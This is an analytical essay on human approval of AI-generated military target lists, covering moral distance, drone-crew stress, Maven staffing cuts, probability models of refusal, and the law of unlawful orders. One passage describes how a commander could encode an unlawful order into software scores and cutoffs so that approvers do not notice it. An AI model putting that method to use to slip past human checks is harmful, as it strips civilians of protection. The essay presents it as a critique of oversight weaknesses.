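Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves ethically from their actions. Physical distance and a screen remove the signs of suffering that might make someone hesitate. When the software then recommends an action, users begin to treat it as an agent that shares the blame. The concern applies to people with the authority to decide as well as to subordinates who follow orders.

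One of her examples is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates how ill a patient is and can help doctors judge whether further treatment is futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but an overworked doctor could come to feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support. Another is a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thought such a friendly picture could make planning deaths feel more like a game.

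The argument is plausible, but it relies partly on other people's research, since Cummings did not test the buffer herself. She cites interviews in which 29 computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for errors, but this does not show that an interface makes people more willing to kill. She also writes that 70 percent of Milgram's volunteers refused when they could see the learner. That figure comes from the version in which they had to touch the learner. When they were only in the same room, 60 percent refused.

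Cummings's best evidence suggests a remedy. In a later flight-simulator experiment by Skitka's team, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall. A commander could therefore shorten the causal distance by telling approvers that they will have to explain their own decisions, without showing anyone more video. Cummings also suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people make less effort in groups. This advice is hard to reconcile with the common practice of adding signatures for safety.

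### Grossman and the Marshall figures

Cummings relies heavily on Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, for the link between distance and killing. In *On Killing* (1995), Grossman argued that most people strongly resist killing, and that this resistance is greatest at arm's length, weakens at rifle and artillery range, and almost disappears in a bomber. According to Cummings, Grossman found many refusals to kill in hand-to-hand combat and virtually none at long range.

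Much of his evidence for the resistance itself came from S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War. According to American Heritage, Marshall claimed that in any group of American infantrymen in combat, no more than a fifth, and often as few as 15 percent, had ever fired at the enemy. He said he had learned this by interviewing groups of soldiers soon after they had fought.

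Marshall's surviving papers contain no statistics to support the claim. For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (2003), Chambers interviewed Frank Brennan, an officer who had escorted Marshall to some of his group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered Marshall asking open questions and taking a few cryptic notes. He recalled that firing came up only incidentally and that Marshall didn't ask every man about it. Chambers concluded that the figure "was probably a guess". Brennan's account of a few interviews in Korea can't establish what Marshall did in Europe, but other records also cast doubt on the figure. Canadian infantry officers who answered questionnaires about combat in 1944 and 1945 complained more about men firing too much than about men not firing.

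Without Marshall's figures, Grossman's claim that nearly everyone resists killing loses its main numerical support. The claim about distance is less affected, because even if only 15 percent of riflemen had fired, this would not show that they would have fired more readily from further away. It is also hard to interpret why bomber crews did not refuse, since they were selected and trained for the job and worked in teams. Milgram's series and the ladybird experiment, though artificial, are better evidence that closeness makes people hesitate.

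### What drone crews report

Drone crews are physically remote from their targets but watch them closely. They are often cited as proof that remote killing becomes like a video game, and almost as often as proof that it is uniquely traumatic. Kelly's *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots* quotes the epidemiologist Jean Lin Otto as saying of drone pilots, "They witness the carnage." She explained that pilots in ordinary aircraft leave as soon as they can, but a drone pilot may look at the same ground for days. Jeangène Vilmer's *Not so remote drone warfare* (2021), which draws on interviews with French crews, similarly describes their work as less distant and less indifferent than people suppose.

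Measured rates of illness are lower than the more dramatic accounts suggest. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 percent had symptoms consistent with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). They compared this with 10 to 18 percent among troops returning from deployment. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by Chinese military doctors, cites an American study in which 8.2 percent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports that the average depression and anxiety scores of 41 Israeli operators were below the level for a diagnosis, although most had watched battlefield scenes.

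Otto's study found that drone pilots had mental health problems at rates similar to those of other pilots, after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments. She had expected the drone pilots' rates to be higher. But pilots are an unusually healthy comparison group. *Diagnoses of Mental Health Disorders Among U.S. Active Component Service Members, 2021–2025* reports that pilots and air crew had the lowest rates of any military occupation, though it does not count drone crews separately.

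All these rates may be too low, partly because a pilot who admits to a mental illness can lose permission to fly. Fewer than 1 percent of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records, compared with 4.3 percent in Chappelle's survey. Strict definitions of PTSD also require a kind of exposure to death or serious injury that may exclude people who watch it on a screen. Xue and colleagues think guilt over killing can be severe in people who don't meet the definition. However, they are inconsistent about how common PTSD is among drone operators, and say at one point that it is as common as among some combat troops, or more so.

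Their review suggests that causal distance may matter, because crews who carry out strikes report more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, although both may see people die. If that difference is real, carrying out a strike adds to the distress of seeing the death. But these studies all measured how operators felt, not whether they refused strikes.

### A crew and a list

People who approve lists may not react as drone crews do. B., the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target, was within about 150 miles of Gaza if he worked anywhere in Israel, so he was far closer to the people he approved for attack than the crew in Nevada was to the convoy. But he described listening for a man's voice, while the crew had watched its targets for hours.

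An approver may never come to see a person on a list as an individual. The approver does not follow the person's daily routine or see a child run out to meet him, and may not learn whether an attack took place or who else was in the house. The crews' distress seems to depend on knowing these things, so their PTSD rates are a poor guide to how list reviewers feel. List reviewers might suffer less and also hesitate less, but there are no comparable measurements of either.

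Approving in bulk also makes each decision seem less consequential. Suppose a reviewer approves 90 names in a day and one in three later leads to a strike. Any single approval probably won't lead to one, and other people still have to find the man and authorise the bombing. A reviewer who thinks about one name at a time can honestly believe that each approval is unlikely to matter, even though the day's approvals contribute to 30 strikes.

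Labels may increase the distance further. In experiments by Webber (2014), people killed more insects, and felt less guilty about it, when the insects had been dehumanised. A score out of 100 gives the reviewer no details about the person to weigh against it, even though it isn't an insult.

### Would a closer view improve refusals?

Milgram's results suggest that approvers would refuse more often if they had to look at the people they may kill. That isn't enough to justify requiring them to look, because the results don't show that the extra refusals would be right. Every refusal in his experiment was justified, since the learner was innocent and wanted to stop, but an approver has to refuse the wrong recommendations and let the right ones through.

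Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and approvers who see only a summary refuse 20 of those and 18 of the 900 correct ones. If a video feed then reveals facts that don't fit the file, such as children arriving each morning, approvers might refuse 50 wrong recommendations and 27 correct ones. But if the video mainly makes them sympathize with every target, they might refuse 30 wrong recommendations and 108 correct ones. Sympathy would be a poor way to catch errors, though some people would welcome the second outcome because it means less killing. Commanders would soon look for approvers who were less easily moved.

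No published trial seems to have tested this with people who approve strikes. The closest result comes from hospitals, where X-rays sometimes end up in the wrong patient's file. In *Increasing Rate of Detection of Wrong-Patient Radiographs* (2013), Srini Tridandapani and colleagues gave ten radiologists pairs of chest X-rays, a few of which came from two different people. The radiologists caught about 13 percent of the mismatches from the X-rays alone and 64 percent when each X-ray came with a photograph of the patient. The photographs helped because they gave evidence of identity, whether or not they also aroused sympathy. A recent photograph could similarly help a target reviewer notice that a tracked phone has changed hands.

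More video doesn't always supply that kind of evidence. The crew at Uruzgan watched hours of it without correcting their mistake, and an overhead camera can't show who is asleep inside a house. But at Minab, one morning of video on a school day would probably have been enough.

Showing approvers the aftermath of a strike comes too late to save anyone in the picture, but it could improve later decisions. Many approvers never find out which of their judgements were wrong, and the aftermath could tell them. But Xue and colleagues describe repeated viewing of strike footage as a source of lasting guilt, and some people may become numb to it. Footage also misses bodies under rubble and seldom shows whether a dead man was a fighter. An approver would learn more from a written account of who died and what information the file had contained about them, and reading it would probably do less damage.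 Somebody would first have to investigate each strike well enough to write that account.

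## Who staffs the approval loop

Checking a target before a strike and investigating the strike afterwards both take people, but armies are learning to find and attack targets with far fewer people. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match what many consider the most efficient targeting cell in American military history. That cell, which handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps needed about 20.

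### What the 20 people do

The corps developed its version of Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and build up to units firing live rounds at practice targets. Intelligence analysts look at the possible targets the software has marked, and the cell identifies and locates each one, drops any it may not lawfully attack, and ranks the rest. A request then goes electronically to a decision-maker in the chain of command. If the decision-maker approves, a firing unit attacks and analysts assess the damage. Without Maven, staff have to collect the images, seek permission and match munitions to targets by hand, so some of the work Maven saves is only clerical.

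Probasco compares the two cells' efficiency but doesn't report how many wrong targets either approved. The comparison is also between exercises and a war. Some of the work has moved outside the cell, since at least 21 companies helped develop the system in 90-day cycles of changes and tests.

She also doesn't break down the 2,000 by job. Kahn and colleagues call them support staff, and most people in a large headquarters collect information, pass it on or keep the networks running. The officer with authority over a strike could refuse it, a lawyer could advise against it, and an analyst could withdraw an identification. At a guess, a few dozen people could have stopped any particular strike. The others could have objected or declined to do their part, but a colleague could usually have done it for them.

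Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If a single cell of 20 people had to make them all, each decision would get 72 seconds if everyone in the cell made decisions, and about 11 seconds if only three people had the authority to decide.

### The chance that somebody refuses

With fewer people involved, there is less chance that one of them will refuse an unlawful task. Let *p* be the probability that any one person refuses. That person goes along with probability 1 − *p*, and if *n* people decide independently, they all go along with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

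chance of at least one refusal = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has an independent 1 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one person refuses is about 18 percent in a cell of 20. In a group of 2,000, a refusal is almost certain, and the chance that nobody refuses is about one in 500 million. Each member of the 20-person cell would have to be more than three times as likely to refuse for the cell to have even a 50 percent chance of a refusal.

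The formula for the chance of stopping the task assumes that any one person can halt it, that people decide independently, and that the commander cannot replace someone who refuses. Real headquarters don't work this way. The table keeps the average refusal probability at 1 percent and varies these assumptions.

| Assumption | 20 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can stop the task, and all decide independently | 18% | Almost 100% |
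| Only 3 of the 20, or 20 of the 2,000, can stop it | 3% | 18% |
| Only those few can stop it, and the commander can replace each refuser once | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Anyone can stop it, but refusals cluster in one task out of ten | 9% | 10% |

Armies have a good reason to let only a few people halt a strike, because the same formula applies to mistaken refusals. If each of 20 people had a veto and wrongly refused 1 percent of lawful strikes, the cell would block 18 percent of them. With 2,000 such people, almost no strike would go ahead. But an order can also remove a useful layer of approval. The Daily Herald reports that in 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth let commanders approve strikes without higher-level authorisation, and that some military leaders had found the extra layers slow.

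Letting a commander replace an officer who refuses weakens a veto even more than having few officers does. If the commander can ask a second officer, both must refuse to block the request, and if each refuses with probability *p* = 1 percent, that happens once in 10,000 times. Even if half of all officers would refuse, five officers would all turn the commander down only 3 percent of the time. It would help to have a rule that a refused request can be resubmitted only with new evidence, or sent to a higher authority with the refusal attached.

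Refusals cluster because people in one headquarters read the same file, have similar training and listen to the same commander. In the table's example, nine unlawful tasks out of ten look acceptable to everyone, and the tenth looks bad enough that each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing. A staff of 2,000 is then barely more likely than a cell of 20 to contain a refuser. The larger staff still has an advantage when one refusal isn't enough to stop a task, because about 200 people would refuse the tenth task, which could halt a headquarters, while the cell would lose about two. The Alpha Group officers in Moscow had all seen the same crowd, and the plotters could not easily replace a whole unit that night.

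### Who chooses the approvers

A commander can be much more selective when filling 20 posts than when filling 2,000. If 90 percent of a pool of 2,000 officers would refuse to take part in an operation, the remaining 200 could not run a headquarters built for 2,000, but they could fill ten cells of 20. Selection is a better reason to worry about small cells than the formula is, because it doesn't depend on people deciding independently. It can also happen without a plot, because commanders like to work with people who get things done, and over several rounds of appointments that preference can produce a cell whose members rarely say no.

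An independent approver would need a boss outside the operation, a performance report written by someone other than the commander, and a post the commander can't take away. Commanders have the authority and the responsibility, but they are judging their own plan. Analysts often know the evidence best, but they usually belong to the organisation that wants the target approved, and they can only advise.

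Lawyers have more formal protection. The Office of Senator Hirono quotes a federal statute that forbids anyone in the Pentagon to interfere with army lawyers' "independent legal advice to commanders". However, a commander may reject that advice, and a lawyer depends on others for the facts. Maurer (2025), in *JAGs Alone Can’t Defend Rule of Law*, argues that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from acting as bulwarks against misuse of the military. (JAGs, or judge advocates, are the armed forces' uniformed lawyers.)

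Civilians from outside the command don't depend on its commander for promotion, but they need security clearances, training and access to information that the command controls. A busy headquarters can also leave them out of meetings. They may refuse strikes too readily, because they don't answer for attacks that those strikes might have prevented.

One partial solution is a *red team*, a group whose job is to challenge a plan. The Pentagon's inspector general, DoD OIG (2026), cites military doctrine that defines it as an independent capability for exploring alternatives, including from the enemy's perspective. A 2022 Pentagon plan called for red teams to help prevent mistaken identification of targets. Red teams have no veto, but their members need less courage to disagree with a colonel because the colonel expects them to disagree.

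### Contractors near the decision

There seems to be no public evidence that private contractors approve American strikes, but they work close to the people who do. At a Scarlet Dragon exercise, Probasco's team watched company engineers teach soldiers and marines to use Maven and collect their complaints. Palantir engineers also accompanied the corps on several deployments abroad.

Contractors have handled evidence too. David Cloud reported in *Civilian Contractors Playing Key Roles in U.S. Drone Operations* (Los Angeles Times, 2011) that the officer who investigated the Uruzgan strike was surprised to find that an American contractor had played a central part in analysing the drone's video. An analyst can influence a decision without having a vote, because whoever describes the video largely determines what the approver thinks it shows.

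Contractors would have a conflict of interest as approvers, because their employer wants to keep selling the system to the organisation asking for the strike. They can, however, be at least as skilled as soldiers doing the same analysis, and an engineer who helped build the software may be the first to notice that it is failing. An engineer who can switch off a failing tool and explain why would be useful, provided that somebody else decides whether to attack.

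### The cuts to civilian-protection staff

The United States had begun to build a staff to assess the risk that strikes posed to civilians. The 2022 plan created the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, with staff in the regional commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon. *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how these specialists watched who entered and left a proposed target, estimated how many civilians were nearby, and asked whether a smaller bomb would do. They could not veto a strike, but in some cases they acted as a red team and argued against one.

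In 2025 most of the military's civilian-protection staff lost or left their posts. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about 90 percent of the mission was gone and that a team of ten at Central Command had shrunk to one. The command later refilled "a handful" of posts for the war in Iran. ProPublica's fuller account in August, republished by Defense One as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), says a full team at Central Command was 16 people and the minimum requirement was nine, and also says only one person remained. The figure of 16 may include unfilled posts. Across the military, the number of staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

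Hegseth had asked the senior commanders first. Nine chose the mildest of his three options, a 65 percent cut, and two rejected all three. Central Command warned that losing the staff would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. Its leaders, whose work the specialists were checking, argued that the programme made their forces more lethal.

Part of the case for the cuts was that the programme was redundant, a word the army's acting secretary used. Other critics said that the law of war and existing targeting rules already protected civilians, so extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. Hegseth wanted the military to concentrate on lethality and later told generals and admirals there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The redundancy argument would be stronger if existing checks reliably caught errors such as the one at Minab. Former staff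 say they would have checked and updated the list of schools and hospitals that forces must not strike. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody can know whether they would have caught the Minab error.

A rough estimate shows how much staffing affects the time available to review each target. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the more than 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. With four 40-hour weeks to prepare, 16 specialists could have spent about two and a half hours on each of 1,000 targets, six could have spent just under an hour, and one could have spent less than ten minutes. In practice they would have skipped the obvious military sites and given more time to the doubtful ones, but one person would still have had to skip a lot.

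Officials proposed cutting the programme in February 2025, and in May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. DoD OIG found that by April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision, but funding for the programme's data system had ended, the steering committee had stopped meeting, and the army had halted its red-team training. DoD OIG warned that the department might be failing to comply with its own legally required policy on civilian casualties. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected the recommendation to draw up a compliance plan.

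*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the centre went from 40 people to nine and developed an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. The assistant may help nine people get through more reports, but it doesn't replace a colleague at a command who can object in a planning meeting.

Part of the programme may return. In April 2026 the same policy chief proposed 70 full-time posts, and the commanders supported him. Fadel and Bowman reported on 31 August that Hegseth had not yet signed the proposal. The following month, a multinational group that the United States had co-founded met to discuss protecting civilians. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation.

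### The dismissed lawyers

In February 2025 Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Joseph Berger and Lieutenant General Charles Plummer, the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force. *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025), an article on Military.com, explains that the navy's top lawyer had already left and that the officer filling in kept her position, though some accounts say Hegseth fired the navy's top lawyer too. Hegseth told reporters he didn't want "roadblocks to orders". In an interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*, he said he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice".

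Senators argued that the dismissals appeared to break the statute on independent advice. This isn't obvious from the statute's wording, which protects the advice without mentioning the adviser's job. Although the two generals did not approve individual strikes, they led the organisations that supply commanders with lawyers, so their removal could affect who gets those legal jobs and how freely junior lawyers speak. ABC 17 News, citing unnamed sources, reports that Berger's office had earlier tried to discuss the legal basis for mass dismissals and that an official had refused to talk to them. The report doesn't establish that this was why he lost his post.

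In March 2026 Hegseth ordered what he called a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the military's legal offices (Olay, 2026, *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*). According to the Department of Defense memo, the aims include reducing duplication, clarifying reporting lines, and having uniformed lawyers concentrate on warfighting while civilian lawyers handle other work. This could put more legal expertise into targeting. But *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that the government had used roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special prosecutors, which works against that aim.

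Keith Scherer, a former air force lawyer, thinks the review will change the corps mainly through recruitment. He told Stars and Stripes (2026) that it "becomes inhospitable to one type and magnetic to another", without any order to that effect. In May Hegseth called for a panel to conduct a second review of the military legal system. He said it was meant to strengthen the system and was "not about tearing anything down", according to Deseret News. It is too early to know what either review will change. Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026) lists a 4 November Pentagon article whose title still describes a review of the system as forthcoming.

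### Would fewer, better approvers be enough?

A small, expert group can be a better check than a crowd. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended strikes are wrong and any one refusal is final. One expert who refuses 60 percent of the wrong recommendations and 2 percent of the correct ones stops 60 wrong strikes and 18 correct ones. Ten poorly informed approvers, who decide independently and each refuse 5 percent of the wrong recommendations and 2 percent of the correct ones, together stop about 40 wrong strikes and 165 correct ones.

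There is some evidence for this view. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as comparable civilians. Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off Maven's algorithms when they noticed accuracy had dropped, which is the kind of judgement a veto needs. Adding posts doesn't guarantee that people with this judgement will fill them. Even before the cuts, 14 parts of the Pentagon told the Defense Department's inspector general that they had trouble hiring and training qualified staff for civilian protection, partly because the military had not defined the skills the job required.

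But expertise mainly helps prevent mistakes. If the target is correct but the order is unlawful, a skilled cell picked by the commander for loyalty will carry it out more efficiently. To guard against this, an army could keep the cell of 20 but give the power to halt a strike to three people with different bosses: the commander, a lawyer whose own branch assigns and assesses him, and a civilian-protection specialist who reports to a separate headquarters. A commander who wanted all three to be compliant would then need help from two other organisations. This would not protect against a defence secretary who controls all three. In 2025 Hegseth overruled the commanders who wanted to keep the specialists who checked their targets.

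## The legal duty to refuse

Even when a defence secretary controls everyone who could halt a strike, the law may still oblige each of them to refuse. Soldiers who carry out a *manifestly unlawful order*, one whose illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person, cannot defend themselves by saying they obeyed. The best-known cases behind this rule are massacres in which the killers could see their victims. The rule works reasonably well against openly criminal instructions, but it offers little help with an approver's usual problem, which is a wrong name that looks no different from the correct ones.

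### Kafr Qasim and My Lai

On 29 October 1956, as Israel went to war with Egypt, its border police brought forward the curfew in a group of Arab villages inside Israel to 5 p.m. The head of one village, Kafr Qasim, learned of the change half an hour beforehand and warned that hundreds of people were out at work and could not know about it. The battalion commander, Major Shmuel Malinki, had told his officers to shoot anyone outdoors after the curfew began. That evening the police at Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly 50 people, including many children, as they came home. Officers in neighbouring villages had the same orders but did not shoot.

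When a military court convicted eight men in 1958, Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a warning flies like a "black flag" above a manifestly unlawful order. The illegality must be plain from the order itself to anyone whose eye is not blind and whose heart is not corrupt, not just to a lawyer. The court sentenced Malinki to 17 years, but he and the others were free by early 1960.

American courts adopted a similar test during the Vietnam War. In March 1968 US soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai, and in 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering at least 22 of them. Calley said his captain, Ernest Medina, had ordered the killings, which Medina denied. The trial judge instructed the jury that orders were no defence if Calley knew they were unlawful, or if a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The Court of Military Appeals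 had used the same words in 1969 in the case of Charles Keenan, a marine who shot a Vietnamese man on a corporal's order.

On appeal, Calley's lawyers asked for a more lenient test, based on what even a soldier of very limited understanding would know. The court upheld his conviction in 1973 because he would have failed either test, since nobody could think it lawful to kill infants and unresisting captives. One of the three judges dissented and favored the lenient test, arguing that armies train soldiers to obey and recruit some who are not very intelligent.

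The men who did the shooting at Kafr Qasim and My Lai needed no further information to see that it was wrong. The farm workers at Kafr Qasim were coming home on bicycles and carts, and the villagers at My Lai were unarmed. Neither court had to decide what a soldier should do when the order looks ordinary and the mistake is in the intelligence behind it.

### Article 33 and the American manual

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, deals with orders in Article 33. A person who commits a crime under orders is responsible for it unless three conditions all hold:

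- the person had a legal obligation to obey
- the person did not know the order was unlawful
- the order was not manifestly unlawful

Under the same article, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. The Nuremberg tribunal's rule was stricter. Judges could reduce a defendant's sentence for following orders, but could not acquit on that ground. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the Rome Statute, but the International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine has joined.

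The US Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, keeps the test from Calley's case. Under its rules, courts also infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so a subordinate disobeys at his own risk. The inference does not apply to a "patently illegal order", such as one to commit a crime.

A *right to refuse* means that the law will not punish someone for saying no, and a *duty to refuse* means that it may punish them for saying yes. American military law combines the two like this:

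| The order | If the subordinate obeys | If the subordinate refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Disobedience, which is an offence |
| Unlawful, but neither the subordinate nor an ordinary person would know it | Orders are a defence | No offence, provided a judge later agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Unlawful, and the subordinate knows it or an ordinary person would | Orders are no defence | No offence |

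The duty to refuse exists only in the bottom row. In the middle row the subordinate has a limited right to refuse, but must decide without knowing how a judge will rule months later. Israeli law gives less protection there, since it excuses disobedience only when the order's illegality was clear and obvious. In both countries, a soldier who seriously doubts that an order is legal but isn't certain therefore has good legal reasons to obey.

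### From a recommendation to an order

An approver should in principle be better placed to refuse than that soldier, because a software recommendation is not an order. An officer whose job is to accept or reject targets disobeys nobody by rejecting one. She can reject a target because she finds the file unconvincing, without having to show that the strike would be illegal or even that the recommendation is wrong.

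Her position changes when a superior tells her how to use the list. She still makes the decision if the instruction is "Review these names by midnight." But "Approve every name above the cut-off unless the voice is a woman's" is an order, and she may breach it if she rejects a man because his file seems to contain too little evidence. The screen and the approval button are the same in both cases, but the second instruction removes most of her discretion. She can refuse it safely only if it is unlawful, and she has a duty to refuse only if she knows it is unlawful or ought to find that obvious.

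Even an order like that may not be manifestly unlawful. Whether it is unlawful at all depends on how reliable the list is, and she may have only her superiors' word for that. An approver who believes a false entry may also have a defence of *mistake of fact*. If she honestly thinks a man is a fighter, she does not intend to kill a civilian. For many offences, American military law requires the belief to be reasonable as well as honest. Under the Rome Statute, the mistake excuses her if it means she lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. A mistake about the law itself, such as thinking that farmers in enemy territory are lawful targets, excuses far less.

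As a side effect, these rules make looking closely risky for an approver who is worried mainly about prosecution. If she opens the file and discovers that the man is a paramedic, she loses both defences and must refuse. She keeps the defences if she never opens it, unless a court finds that she deliberately avoided the truth or that her ignorance was unreasonable.

### One lieutenant, two instructions

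Suppose a lieutenant receives a list of 20 people whom software has marked as members of an enemy force, and her commander tells her to review it by midnight. The fourteenth person is a paramedic, whom the law protects. The software marked him because fighters keep phoning him. They call when they have wounded for him to collect. His entry shows a score of 84 and the word "logistics".

The instruction is lawful on its face, and nothing about the fourteenth entry stands out. The lieutenant can reject it, but the manifest-illegality rule doesn't require her to, because she doesn't know who he is and an ordinary person would not know either. If she approves the entry and he dies, she can plead a mistake of fact, and she will probably succeed if the file gave her reasonable grounds for her belief.

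Now suppose she also knows that the software is right about nine names in ten. If its errors are independent, the chance that all 20 names are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. She can be fairly sure that someone on the list should not be there, but she cannot tell who. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue from Lavender's reported 10 percent error rate that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it was not allowed to attack. In their view, this breaches the rules on distinction and proportionality, and the individuals involved may be guilty of war crimes.

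The argument is stronger against the people who set the policy than against the lieutenant. Courts would normally look at each attack separately, and she can truthfully say of each man that he is probably a fighter. The law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but no treaty sets a percentage, and military lawyers disagree about how much doubt is enough. The commander who knew the error rate and still dropped the second check has a weaker defence, because he chose the policy for the whole list.

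The next morning the commander instructs the lieutenant to approve every adult male in a certain district as a target. This time she can judge the order without a file. Some of the men will be farmers, teachers and hospital patients, and being a man of a certain age in a certain place does not make anyone a lawful target. The order is manifestly unlawful, so she must refuse it. If she obeys, she cannot plead a mistake of fact, because she has made none.

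But the commander could get nearly the same result without giving that order. He could have the software add points for being male and living in the district, lower the cut-off until most of the men are above it, and send her the names in batches of 20. Each entry would carry a score and look like the paramedic's. Whoever changed the settings would know what they had done, but the lieutenant might not. A criminal order that an ordinary person would have recognised can become a list of separate errors that nobody downstream is bound to notice. An approver needs to see the cut-off, any recent changes to it, and how many of the district's men are above it to know which kind of list she has.

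### The duty to check

A separate rule does cover the paramedic. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The article also requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, treats the duty to verify as binding custom.

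This duty has a much lower threshold than manifest illegality because it applies before anyone knows that something is wrong. If the lieutenant could compare her list with the ambulance service's staff register in ten minutes, she should. Several governments define "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Just Security argues that this requires at least reasonably current data, particularly for a building, which stays in one place and is visible in satellite images.

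It is less clear who owes the duty. The treaty's phrase "those who plan or decide" plainly covers the commander who approves a strike. Switzerland at first accepted the duty only for officers commanding a battalion or more, but dropped that reservation in 2005. According to Just Security's account of American doctrine, targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander share the duty. An analyst who confirms identities arguably helps plan the attack. Sharing the duty suits a large headquarters, but each person can easily assume that someone else did the checking.

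The duty to verify is also harder to enforce against individuals. A state can breach it through carelessness, but the Rome Statute requires intent for the war crime of attacking civilian objects, so an honest targeting error based on old data would fall well short of that standard. Just Security suggests dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic charge, because prosecutors need only show that the person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. That offence applies only to people subject to military law, so it would usually not cover a civilian official or a software supplier.

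### The reasonable commander

Courts and military lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, not by how the strike turned out. An early example is General Lothar Rendulic, who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he believed Soviet troops were close behind his retreating army. They were not, but an American tribunal acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because his belief had been reasonable given what he knew.

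*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, applies this standard to decision-support systems. The note is mainly about proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. A reasonable commander has to weigh the two case by case, and Dorsey worries that software turns this judgment into arithmetic. If a program estimates four civilian deaths, a commander may stay close to that number even after new information suggests a higher one, a habit psychologists call *anchoring*. Commanders who keep accepting such estimates may also lose the skill of making their own. Target lists can also grow so long that staff skip verification altogether.

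Dorsey sees an earlier form of the problem in the *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number of expected civilian deaths below which a strike may go ahead without higher-level approval. The American military and some of its allies have used such values. They are not unlawful in themselves, because they determine who must approve a strike, and that person must still decide whether the expected harm is excessive. But staff may come to treat the number as an allowance. Two of the Israeli officers who spoke to Yuval Abraham described their fixed limits on civilian deaths in much the same way.

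Dorsey accepts that these systems can also help to protect civilians, and the reasonable-commander standard allows a commander to rely on one, just as he may rely on a competent staff officer. But a reasonable commander would want to know how often the system is wrong, whether anyone has tested it on this kind of target, and what evidence exists apart from its score. A commander who never asked would find it hard to argue that his reliance was reasonable.

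This standard could weaken over time because it depends partly on what competent commanders normally do. If they all come to accept the software's answer after a glance, a court may start to treat the glance as reasonable.

### Can 20 seconds be enough?

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a review lasting seconds can ever meet the duty to verify. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the practice Abraham's sources described in Gaza does not meet it. They distinguish time shortages inherent in the situation from those that commanders create. A radar warning of a nuclear missile typically leaves less than 30 minutes before impact, and nobody can extend that time. In Gaza, by the officers' accounts, the pressure came from superiors who wanted more targets. If that is right, commanders can hardly argue that proper checks were not feasible, because they created the hurry.

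The opposing argument is that Article 57 sets no minimum time and does not require one person to do all the checking. If an analyst has already spent hours on a file, 20 seconds might be ample for an officer who only has to confirm that the required sources are there. The Israeli army's stated directives imply a process like this, and it is consistent with Brian Cox's argument that lawyers need not read every file. A few seconds may also be all that anyone has when a rocket crew is about to fire.

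Much of this dispute is about facts. A 20-second look can satisfy Article 57 only if someone has already verified the file or nothing more was feasible. The earlier rough calculation suggests that more was feasible in Gaza. With 50 reviewers on duty day and night, working in shifts, the army could have spent half an hour on each of the 37,000 names in a little over 15 days. B. described 20-second looks that replaced verification. His account is evidence that this happened, but Amoroso and colleagues treat it as the army's practice, which one officer's testimony is not enough to establish.

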